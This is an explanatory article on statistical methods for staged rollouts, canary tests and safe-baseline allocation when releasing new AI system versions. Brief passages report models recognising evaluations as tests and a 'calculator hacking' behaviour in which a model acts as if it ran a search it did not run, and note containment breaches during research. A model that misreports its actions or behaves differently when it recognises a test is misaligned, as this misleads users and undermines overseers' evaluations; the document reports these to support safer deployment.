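# Safe-baseline sampling in staged rollouts and adaptive tests of AI systems

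## Staged rollouts and how trials are divided

In a staged rollout, operators release a new version of a system to a growing share of users or requests, and decide at each stage whether to expand the release, hold it at its current size or withdraw it. The new version is called the candidate, and the version already in use, whose record the operators accept, is called the baseline. Both run during the rollout, so the operators need a rule for choosing which one handles each incoming request. Safe-baseline sampling is the family of rules that send most requests to the baseline and give the candidate only as many as the operators could tolerate going wrong.

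Staged rollouts come from software engineering. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a version built at Uber. In its sample five-day schedule, the new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. On each of the first four days, a control group of equal size keeps the old version for comparison. Any remaining users also keep the old version, but the analysis excludes their data. The set-up resembles an A/B test, in which a company splits users at random between two versions and compares the results. However, a staged rollout is meant to find out whether a feature does damage, rather than whether it succeeds.

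### From offline tests to full release

Before any user meets a candidate, its developers run it on stored or invented cases. Such offline tests are cheap and, if well contained, harmless, but they are weak evidence of how often a model will fail in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, give three reasons. The cases cover too few uses, evaluators pick them for difficulty, and models can often recognise a test. On the last point the gap is wide: a detector built on the model GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. (That measures how recognisable the tests are. It does not measure how much the model changed its behaviour on recognising them.)

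Their remedy is a better offline test, which cuts off past conversations with the deployed model at a user's message and has the candidate write the next reply. When the live rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately hard prompts on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, though, simply forecasting that no rate would change scored at least as well overall. The replay also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the production environment, which engineers may be able to fix. Sample size is a harder limit, because a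 failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

A shadow test sends the candidate a copy of each live request and logs its answer, while the user sees only the baseline's answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk clinical uses, because staff can check the candidate's accuracy on real cases without exposing patients to it. A shadow test cannot show anything that depends on the candidate's answer taking effect, such as how the user would have replied. This is a bigger problem for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools. An agent that really sends an email is no longer being tested in shadow, but if something blocks the email, testers have to guess how the rest of the task would have gone. Even when the candidate takes no actions, the copied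 requests can distort the comparison. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives the case of two versions that share a cache, where the duplicated requests make the candidate look faster than it is.

In a canary release, users receive the candidate's answers to a small and usually random share of live requests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that most safety-critical network deployments go through shadow mode first and start a canary only once the risk is bounded. Keeping the share small limits the harm. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. Such a small increase can hide the defect, so the team has to count errors for each version separately. A restricted release to selected partners differs from a canary because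 the developer picks the users.

Full release ends the comparison, since no baseline trials remain. The team can still monitor the new system and go back to the old one, but *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that an older model may need the older search indexes and data transformations it depended on. Lonkar (2026) also notes, in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, that a rollback restores the configuration but does not undo irreversible outside actions.

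### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, according to who uses the model and what it can access. A model must pass a safety review to advance. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses the model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a program can access. Alignment, roughly the fit between a model's conduct and what its developers intend, is least certain in this stage, so OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment opens it to people and organisations more broadly. As access widens, more of the protection has to come from the model's alignment and from system-level controls.

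At the internal stage, employees can already let a model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. It also reports a halt during research. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

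OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during restricted internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that its evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that a small early stage can reveal problems that offline tests miss, but it doesn't show how many such problems a small stage would also miss.

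Stages like these control exposure through people and permissions, but they don't determine how many requests a candidate should handle at each stage or how well it must handle them to advance. Those are statistical questions, and a single example can introduce the terms needed to discuss them.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. The baseline succeeds on 99% of them, so about 100 fail. Nobody knows the candidate's rate.

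A trial is a single request, handled by one of the two systems and then scored. The score is the outcome, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. In practice it may come from an error code, a complaint or a language model that grades the answer. Lindon, of Netflix, mentions this last source. A system's allocation is the share of trials it gets. With a 5% allocation, the candidate handles about 500 requests a day.

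Randomisation means that chance decides which 500 requests the candidate gets. For each request, the software picks the candidate with probability 0.05. Any other method, such as sending it the night-time requests or those from volunteers, might give it easier or harder requests, and its scores would then reflect their difficulty as well as the system's performance. Uber's framework randomises by user rather than by request, so each person stays on one version.

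The mean of the outcomes is the fraction that succeeded, and it estimates the true success rate, p. Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their mean. For an outcome that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The mean of n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is its standard deviation, the typical size of the error. With 500 trials and p at 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points.

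That is a large error when the difference at stake is one point. A candidate as good as the baseline will fail 5 times in 500 on average, give or take about 2. A candidate with a 98% success rate, which would double the number of failures after full release, will fail 10 times on average, give or take about 3. Suppose the team stops the rollout if it counts 10 or more failures in a day. This rule will cause a false alarm on about 3% of days with the equally good candidate, and will catch the worse one on only slightly more than half of days. If the number of trials is fixed, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Lowering it to 8, for example, raises the chance of catching the worse candidate to about 78%, but also raises the chance of a false alarm to about 13%.

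A confidence bound turns the same uncertainty into a limit on p. A 95% lower bound is a number calculated from the data by a method that yields a figure above the true rate at most 5% of the time. One simple method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of independent, bounded quantities. With probability at least 1 − α,

p ≥ (observed mean) − √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

For 495 successes in 500 trials and α = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula subtracts 5.5 percentage points from the observed 99%, giving a bound of 93.5%. This bound is very cautious because the formula allows for the largest variance that outcomes between 0 and 1 can have. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 97.9%. Four days at the same failure rate, with 20 failures in 2,000 trials, would raise the exact bound to about 98.5%. Lonkar's test for updates that AI agents write for themselves uses Hoeffding's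 formula and requires that the candidate not change during the test and that the samples be fresh.

All these figures assume that the trials are stationary and independent. Trials are stationary if the outcome probabilities stay the same throughout the test. If a candidate's success rate is 99% on Monday and 97% on Saturday, its trials are not stationary, and its average for the week is not accurate for either day. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises this problem for canary releases of models, where traffic may shift during the comparison. Trials are independent if, given the success rates, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Ten failures from one user retrying the same request are less informative than ten failures from ten unrelated users.

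### What each candidate trial buys and risks

Every request that goes to the candidate provides information about it and risks harm to whoever made the request. If the candidate succeeds at rate p, moving n requests to it adds n(0.99 − p) failures on average, while the uncertainty about p shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many trials and, if the candidate is worse, causes four times as many extra failures. With a candidate at 95%, 500 trials would cause an average of 20 extra failures and 2,000 would cause 80, compared with 400 a day under full release.

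How much a small share of traffic protects users depends on what delays detection. In its calculation, Google assumes that a team takes about the same time to notice and reverse a bad release whatever share of traffic it receives. Under that assumption, a 5% canary does a twentieth of the damage of a full release. The assumption is reasonable for a gross defect. A candidate that fails 20% of requests produces about 100 failures on its first day when the team expected 5, so most of the delay comes from people and tools.

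When a defect is slight, giving the candidate a small share of traffic does not reduce the number of failures needed to detect it. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 99% one, with little chance of error either way, takes roughly 2,000 trials. A 98% candidate produces about 20 extra failures in those trials, whether it handles them over four days at a 5% share or in five hours at full traffic. The small share still allows time for late reports to arrive and limits the damage if the defect turns out to be gross. But if the candidate is better than the baseline, each day at 5% leaves 9,500 requests with the worse system.

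Rare, severe failures are the hardest to learn about in this way. After n independent trials without one, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. Ten days at a 5% share give 5,000 trials. If none of these has a severe failure, the results are still compatible with a rate of 0.06%, or six severe failures a day after full release.

Many teams set the allocation by rule of thumb. Under the protocol in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a change to the instructions that steer a language model must first pass an offline test suite. The team then exposes 5–10% of traffic to the change, watches for 24–48 hours, and rolls it back at once if the measures decline. For the assistant in the example, that means 500 to 2,000 candidate trials. The upper end is a reasonable number, but with only 500 trials the 10-failure rule would miss a doubling of the failure rate almost half the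 time. Other rules fix the allocation by calculation or change it as results arrive. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, have software choose the size of each stage.

### Five premises of the usual safety argument

When a team expands a rollout, it usually reasons that a larger share of requests is acceptably safe because the candidate has done about as well as the baseline on a small share. This inference depends on five premises.

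1. The team knows the baseline's success rate, and that rate still holds. In the example, 99% is what the baseline would achieve on today's requests, and not only what it achieved when somebody last measured it.
2. The candidate's past rate predicts its rate at the next stage. If it succeeded on 99% of its requests at a 5% share, it will do the same at 20%.
3. Trials are independent. Given the success rates, a failure on one request leaves the chance of failure on every other request unchanged.
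4. The record includes harms in time. The team learns of every failure that should count against the candidate, and learns of it before deciding on the next stage.
5. Early users resemble later ones. In whatever affects success, the people and tasks in the first 5% are a fair sample of the 95% still to come.

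## The baseline as comparison and as protection

During a rollout, the team compares the candidate's results with the baseline's. The baseline also provides protection by handling requests that would otherwise go to the candidate. The same baseline trials serve both purposes, but each purpose calls for a different allocation. A precise comparison needs roughly as many candidate trials as baseline trials, while protection is greatest when the candidate gets none.

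### Allocating trials for precision

Suppose N₁ trials go to the candidate and N₀ to the baseline, N in all. The team estimates the difference in success rates by subtracting one observed mean from the other. The two systems handle different requests, so if trials are independent the errors in the two means are unrelated and their variances add up:

variance of the estimated difference = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

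Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of a single outcome for the candidate and the baseline. Each equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is that system's success rate.

Moving one trial from the baseline to the candidate lowers the first term by about σ₁²/N₁² and raises the second by about σ₀²/N₀². The variance is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when N₁/N₀ = σ₁/σ₀. Each system should therefore get trials in proportion to its standard deviation. The candidate's share is then σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), and the variance is (σ₁ + σ₀)²/N. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

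Missing the ideal share slightly raises the variance only a little. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, calculates that an equal split gives about 11% more variance than Neyman allocation when one standard deviation is twice the other, and that it never more than doubles the variance. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.099 for a baseline at 99% and 0.140 for a candidate at 98%. The ideal share for the candidate is 58%, and an equal split has only 3% more variance. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) describes the equal split as standard practice in A/B testing. It is a sensible default because it comes close to the best precision and doesn't require knowing the standard deviations in advance.

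The 58% share also shows that Neyman allocation has little to do with safety. When both success rates are above 50%, the system that fails more often has more variable outcomes, so it gets more trials. A candidate with a 95% success rate would get 69% of them. *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* (2026) applies the formula to three treatments with success rates of 50%, 60% and 80%. The best treatment gets about 29% of the trials and the worst gets about 36%.

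### The price of a small share

A worse candidate causes extra failures in proportion to its number of trials, N₁, so the only way to reduce them is to reduce N₁.

When both systems have the same standard deviation σ and the candidate's share is π, the variance of the estimated difference is σ²/(Nπ(1 − π)). This is 4σ²/N for an equal split and about 101σ²/N, or 25 times as much, for a 1% share. The table gives the figures for one day of the running example, with 10,000 requests and a candidate at 98%.

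| Candidate's share | Candidate trials | Extra failures, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1.40 points |
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 0.63 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.24 points |

The true difference is one point. A day at an equal split would clearly distinguish it from noise, but after a day at 1%, the typical error is larger than the difference.

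The factor of 25 compares tests with the same total number of requests. A team that can wait could instead run a test at a 1% share until it is as precise as one at an equal split. If the candidate and baseline have equal variances, this takes 25 times as many requests in total, but only about half as many candidate trials. The many baseline trials make the baseline estimate almost exact, so the candidate estimate can be less precise. A small share therefore makes the test longer but somewhat reduces exposure to the candidate.

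The team loses that saving if it discards most of the baseline's results, as Uber's framework does at the 1% stage. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, limiting the control group to the size of the candidate group almost doubles the variance of the estimated difference, compared with using all the baseline users.

### Several candidates and one baseline

A team testing several candidates at once, such as four versions of one model's instructions, can compare them all with the same baseline group. Each baseline trial then improves every comparison, while a candidate trial improves only one, so the baseline should get more trials than any single candidate.

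If the baseline has N₀ trials, each of K candidates has n trials, and all outcomes have variance σ², one more baseline trial lowers the sum of the variances of the K candidate-baseline differences by about Kσ²/N₀². One more trial for a single candidate lowers it by about σ²/n². For a fixed total number of trials, the sum is smallest when these two reductions are equal, which happens when N₀ = √K × n. With four candidates, the baseline gets one third of the trials and each candidate gets one sixth, so 12,000 trials are split into 4,000 for the baseline and 2,000 for each candidate.

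Each comparison then has a variance of 9σ²/N. This would rise to 10σ²/N if all five systems got equal shares of the trials, or if the baseline got half. Running four separate tests, each with its own baseline group, would raise it to 16σ²/N, so sharing the baseline reduces variance far more than getting the ratio exactly right.

The square-root rule is well known in medicine, where a trial often compares several doses of a drug with one control. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, a review of trial methods, credits the rule to the statistician Charles Dunnett. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) gives the closed-form derivation that his paper lacked. The review also cites work by Wason and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning the ratio usually gained little in trials that drop treatments along the way.

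The rule assumes that all the candidates run from start to finish. In *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) work out the best allocation when a second treatment joins late and the aim is to minimize the larger of the two variances. If it joins after half of the planned patients have enrolled, the best plan is to run two separate trials in a row, each split equally between treatment and control. A large control group also uses up patients who could have tested other treatments. In simulations for *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder*, always assigning half the patients to the control allowed about 6.1 treatments to be tested per 1,000 patients, compared with 8.6 when all groups had equal shares.

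The square-root rule makes comparisons more precise but does not protect users. With four candidates, it sends two thirds of all requests to unproven systems. If the team instead caps the candidates at a combined 5% of requests, each gets 1.25%, and each comparison has nine times the variance it would have under the square-root rule. Under this cap, the baseline has more trials than the comparisons need, and adding a fifth candidate would leave fewer trials for each of the other four.

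### Whether a known baseline needs more trials

Suppose the baseline has already handled a million requests and succeeded on 99% of them. If those trials were independent, they fix its success rate to within about 0.01 percentage points. If the team treats this rate as exact, the term σ₀²/N₀ disappears from the variance formula. For the comparison alone, every new trial should then go to the candidate.

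But sending every new trial to the candidate is a full release, with no protection. The old record is also a fair comparison only while the baseline's success rate stays the same, and a change in the requests or the scoring can shift that rate. Suppose the recorded rate is 99%, but this week's requests are harder and the baseline would now succeed on only 98.5% of them. An equally good candidate will also score about 98.5%, half a point below the record. After 10,000 candidate trials, the standard deviation of the candidate's mean is only 0.12 points, so the team will wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the candidate is inferior. If the requests have become easier, comparing the candidate with the old record can hide a real defect.

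Baseline trials from the same period and the same kind of traffic as the candidate's are a concurrent control. A change in the requests affects both systems, so the team avoids mistaking it for a difference between them. If the change affects them unequally, the comparison shows how they differ on current requests, which is what the team needs to know. Clinical statisticians have debated for years whether to add older controls as well. Bofill Roig and colleagues note that older controls can make a trial more precise but can also bias it if results drift over time. A regression can correct for the drift if the drift shifts all the groups by the same amount.

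In a staged rollout, there is little to gain from the risk of using the old record in place of a concurrent control. If both systems' outcomes have equal variance, the baseline's trials contribute only 5% of the variance in the estimated difference when the new system gets 5% of requests, and 1% when it gets 1%. Even knowing the baseline's rate exactly would remove only that much variance. The concurrent control also adds no work, since the baseline has to handle the remaining requests anyway. The old record is still useful for planning the test and for detecting changes in the baseline's rate.

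### Sample sizes for rare harms

When failures are rare, estimating their rate precisely takes a very large number of requests. Suppose the baseline causes a severe failure in 1 of every 10,000 requests, and the team wants to detect a candidate that causes 2 in 10,000. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, which is called the power of the test.

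Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, give the standard formula for large samples. If the true difference is d and its estimate has standard deviation s, then

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided error of 5%. Power reaches 80% when d/s is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. With d = 0.0001, the variance s² must therefore be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. A single outcome has a variance of about 0.0002 for the candidate and 0.0001 for the baseline. At an equal split, each system needs about 0.0003/s² trials, or 185,000. The next table shows what happens at smaller shares, with 10,000 requests a day.

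| Candidate's share | Candidate trials | All trials | Duration | Extra severe failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185,000 | 371,000 | 37 days | 18.5 |
| 5% | 127,000 | 2.5 million | 8 months | 12.7 |
| 1% | 124,000 | 12.4 million | 3.4 years | 12.4 |

Going from an equal split to a 5% share prevents about six severe failures and adds about seven months. Going from 5% to 1% prevents less than one more and adds over two and a half years. However small the share, the candidate still has to produce enough failures of its own to show that its rate is higher, and that sets a floor on the harm. (The formula is rough when it expects only about 25 failures from the candidate. An exact calculation for the 1% share gives roughly 90,000 candidate trials, which would still take about two and a half years.)

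Few teams would keep a candidate in testing for that long. A company with 10 million requests a day could finish the 1% test in just over a day, but a small operator cannot count live failures to rule out that a candidate has doubled a harm this rare.

The same arithmetic applies in drug safety research, where researchers respond by enlarging the comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that could enrol about 1,250 treated patients within two years. The researchers added a concurrent control group of similar size. To gain statistical power, they also compared the treated patients with 10,000 patients from outside the concurrent period. With equal variances, replacing 1,250 controls with 10,000 would cut the variance of the comparison by 44%. But using patients from another period carries the risk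 of bias described above.

### When no failures appear

The earlier bound of 3/n, for a candidate that gets through n independent trials without a severe failure, is known as the rule of three. If the true rate of severe failure is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

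*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. It also warns that the result can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before giving weight to a count of zero.

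Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests of AI models. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is about 0.57%. A clean result is useful for common failures, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level, but it is almost useless for rare ones. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with half that rate, so passing barely favours the safer model. One harmful answer in the 520 shifts the odds a little more, by a factor of 1.54 towards the higher rate.

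The rule of three is a poor substitute for comparing the candidate with the baseline when the baseline sometimes fails. If the baseline fails severely once in every 10,000 trials on average, a candidate must complete 30,000 trials without a severe failure to bring its upper bound down to that rate. A candidate with the same failure rate as the baseline will do this only 5% of the time, so a team that requires it will reject nearly every candidate that is as safe as its current system. The rule is better suited to harms that the baseline practically never causes, where any failure by the candidate would be a reason to stop.

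### Learning the standard deviations during the test

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the team doesn't know for a new system. Yamin shows that estimating them from a small pilot and putting the estimates into the formula can produce a very poor allocation, and rare failures are the worst case. If a system has no failures in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives it no further trials. Suppose both systems succeed on 99% of requests and each gets 50 pilot trials. Each then has a 61% chance of a pilot without failures, and nearly half the time this happens to exactly one of them. All the remaining trials then go to the other system. If that is the candidate, the baseline gets no more trials, and its protection is lost entirely because of one or two failures in the candidate's pilot.

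Yamin's alternative is to compute a confidence interval for each standard deviation and apply the Neyman formula to the midpoints. For example, if the intervals are 0.20 to 0.40 for the candidate and 0.10 to 0.30 for the baseline, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, and the candidate gets 60% of the trials. After a small pilot, both intervals are wide and similar, so the split stays close to equal. Yamin simulated the rules on data from well-known field experiments. In the seven designs with two groups, an equal split had at most 0.84% more variance than the ideal split. In five of those designs, the plain formula left one group without any trials in some runs after a pilot of 30. The midpoint rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an equal split on average. The rule is a sound fix, but the 0.84% figure suggests that an unequal split seldom improves two-group tests much.

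Other methods adjust the allocation after every trial. Researchers judge them by their Neyman regret, which is their extra variance compared with the best fixed allocation chosen with full knowledge of the outcomes. In *Sigmoid-FTRL*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) present a method that also uses information about each subject to reduce the variance and does not assume that outcomes are stationary. Its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T trials, and they prove that no method can have a faster rate under their conditions. Earlier work had reached the faster rate of log(T)/T for independent outcomes from one unchanging distribution. At 10,000 trials, leaving constants aside, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.0009, so learning the right allocation is considerably slower without the assumption that outcomes are stationary.

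These methods serve only the comparison. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) combines comparison and protection in one objective, which adds the error of the estimates to the harm from assigning people to worse options during the test. Two of its three rules mix an algorithm that favours the option doing best with sampling meant to improve the estimates. All three improve at the same rate as the best fixed allocation chosen with full information, in proportion to N^(−1/3). Someone still has to decide how much precision is worth one extra failure, and an objective that trades precision against failures does not limit the harm.

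Adaptive rules also have to suit the way companies run experiments. Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* that most tests change their allocation only a few times, if at all. They simulated 241 settings based on 78 experiments at ASOS, a fashion retailer, where the effects of a change varied from day to day. When the aim was to find the best option, standard adaptive rules often did worse than equal allocation because they reacted too strongly to early results.

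### Collecting data under a safety condition

Wan and colleagues describe a system as a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among possible actions. Given a baseline policy and a candidate policy, they look for a third policy to collect data for estimating the difference between the two as precisely as possible. To protect performance, the third policy's expected reward must stay at or above (1 − ε) times the baseline's, where ε is the fraction of the baseline's performance that the team is willing to risk.

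If nothing is known about the rewards, the condition has to hold in the worst case. Any single action might be the only one that yields any reward, so the data-collecting policy must choose each action at least (1 − ε) times as often as the baseline does. When the only choice is which of two systems handles a request, setting ε to 5% means the baseline must get at least 95% of requests, and the best design is an ordinary 5% canary.

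The approach helps more when the two policies share actions. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidate with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both choose C equally often, so trials of C give no information about the difference between them. The usual safe practice is to follow the candidate on a fraction ε of requests and the baseline on the rest, which gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.13 and 0.50 when ε is 10%. The safety condition also permits choosing B, the action with the least data, on all of that 10%, which gives 0.36, 0.19 and 0.45. On the measure that Wan and colleagues minimise in place of the unknown variance, this is 23% better than the usual mixture and practically equal to an A/B test that gives half of all requests to the candidate.

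Past data can loosen the condition, because the guarantee then has to hold only for reward rates consistent with the data. The earlier candidate had 495 successes in 500 trials and a cautious lower bound of 93.5%. If the baseline's rate is 99% and ε is 1%, the candidate can receive 1% of requests under the worst-case rule, but 18% under this bound. The old data are therefore more useful for protection than for comparison, though they still have to describe current conditions.

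In simulations with ten actions and 500 trials, Wan and colleagues' designs almost never broke the safety condition and were more precise than the simple mixture and an earlier safe method. A/B tests were slightly more precise when ε was very small but caused considerable losses. The designs are easy to run because they are fixed before the test begins. They suit systems that choose from a list, such as a tool that ranks search results. Two language models writing free text will rarely produce the same answer, so the designs have much less overlap to use.

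Later work on overlapping policies reports large savings in traffic. In the simulations of *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026), one design needed 39% to 51% as many trials as an equal split to reach the same error. However, the most precise split can again provide less protection. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* compares a cautious policy, which nearly always takes one safe action, with an exploratory policy that spreads half its choices over 100 actions. The most precise split gave 81% of the traffic to the exploratory policy and reduced the variance by about 18%.

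Two papers extend safe data collection to tasks with several steps, where an early action affects which situations come later. *SaVeR* (2024) looks for a way to collect data while keeping the expected return close to the baseline's. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) derives the policy with the least variance that meets a safety constraint, and proves that its estimates are more precise than those from running the candidate itself.

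Wan and colleagues' condition limits the expected loss per trial, so the total loss it permits grows with the length of the test. At 10,000 requests a day and an ε of 5%, a candidate that always failed would cause 495 extra failures a day until someone stopped it.

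## What it means to stay within a safe limit

Wan and colleagues limit the expected loss on each trial. A team can instead limit the running total of losses, set a minimum for each choice, or set a fixed cap on total losses for the whole test. These limits differ little while a candidate works well, but they allow very different amounts of harm when it fails.

### Limits on the total and on each choice

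Let μ₀ be the baseline's success rate, and let mₛ be the success rate of whichever system handles trial s. The cumulative limit requires that

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t at every trial t

where α is the fraction of the baseline's performance that the team is willing to give up. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, proposed it for a company that wants to try new web pages but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue. (A bandit problem is one of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards.)

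The difference between the two sides is credit that the team can use to test the candidate. Each baseline trial adds αμ₀ to the credit, and each trial of a candidate with success rate p changes it by p − (1 − α)μ₀. In the running example, with μ₀ at 99% and α at 1%, a baseline trial adds 0.0099, and a trial of a candidate that always fails subtracts 0.9801, 99 times as much. A team with no credit therefore needs 99 baseline trials to cover one trial of a candidate it knows nothing about.

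The stage-wise limit applies to each trial separately:

mₜ ≥ b at every trial t.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) sets the threshold b a fixed distance below the baseline's expected reward. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets it at (1 − α)μ₀, which is 98.01% in the example. Adding up the t inequalities shows that choices that meet this threshold every time also meet the cumulative limit. Choices that meet the cumulative limit can still miss the threshold on some trials, because good trials can make up for bad ones.

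An absolute safety budget, C, is a fixed number of lost successes. Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2022), in *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget*, compare the actual outcomes, xₛ, with the baseline's known average, and stop the test as soon as

μ₀t − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) ≥ C.

With the budget C at 100, a candidate with a 98% success rate would last about 10,000 candidate trials on average. The budget stays at 100 however long the test runs, whereas the cumulative limit allows 99 more lost successes for every 10,000 requests. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) offers an intermediate option, a bound on the expected loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 10,000 trials to a million would raise such a bound by about half, while a fractional limit would allow 100 times as much loss.

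### Expectation, probability and the time of checking

The cumulative limit above counts success rates, so luck does not affect it. Wu and colleagues also state it for actual outcomes. That version compares the total with what the baseline would have scored on the same requests, which is unknown for requests the candidate handled. If the baseline's average is used instead, any failure in the first 50 trials breaks the limit, which happens about 40% of the time even if the baseline handles every request. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) nevertheless limits actual rewards, for fields such as health care and investment where people cannot accept extra losses.

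The team doesn't know the candidate's success rate, so any rule that uses the candidate can break a limit on success rates by mistake. The high-probability form of the limit requires it to hold at every trial with probability at least 1 − δ. The expectation form requires only that the expected total stay above (1 − α)μ₀t.

Suppose a rule uses only the baseline with probability 99%, and otherwise sends every request to a candidate that always fails. Its expected total is 99% of the baseline's, so it meets the expectation form with α at 1%. The high-probability form excludes this rule if δ is 0.1%. If δ is 1%, it allows the rule, because it doesn't limit the damage in the unlucky 1% of cases. A company that launches hundreds of small changes may reasonably care about the average, but a small δ gives more protection to a team with one large rollout.

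Wu and colleagues show how to get the expectation form from the high-probability form by reducing α to (α − δ)/(1 − δ). This leaves enough margin to cover a total loss in the fraction δ of cases where the high-probability guarantee may fail. If α is 1% and δ is 0.1%, the reduced α is 0.90%.

When the team checks the limit also matters. Over a year of 3.65 million requests, a 1% limit that applies only at the end would let a useless candidate fail 36,500 times in a row from the first day, provided that the baseline handled all the other requests. A limit that applies at every moment forbids this, since the team starts with no credit. Wu and colleagues prove that checking only at the end does not improve the best worst-case guarantee on regret, the reward lost by not always using the best option. In their simulations, though, a method that had to meet the limit only at the end gained a significant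 advantage by exploring early.

Many teams review a rollout at set times, such as once a day. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) analyses limits that are checked this way and finds that the limit no longer adds to the bound on regret when the gaps between checks are long enough. Long gaps also expose users to failures between checks. With a daily check and α at 1%, the candidate may fail 100 times in the first few minutes. If a check can come at any time, the rule has to be cautious on every trial.

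### A million successes as credit

Suppose the baseline has handled a million requests over 100 days, and the team has counted all of them towards a cumulative limit with α at 1%. This gives the team a credit of 9,900. The team then releases the candidate to everyone, and the candidate fails every time. Each failure uses up 0.9801 of the credit, so the limit still holds after 10,101 consecutive failures. At 10,000 requests a day, nobody would get a useful answer for slightly more than a full day, whereas a normal day has about 100 failures.

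A sensible rule would drop such a candidate long before the credit ran out, but then the rule's estimates would be protecting the users and the limit would add nothing. If failure reports took a day to arrive, those estimates would not help either.

Carrying credit forward is reasonable in the case Wu and colleagues had in mind, because last month's revenue can cover this month's loss. But good answers to last month's users don't help the people whose requests fail today. The credit of 9,900 is also only the team's unused permission to do worse, not a surplus, because the baseline succeeded at its usual 99%.

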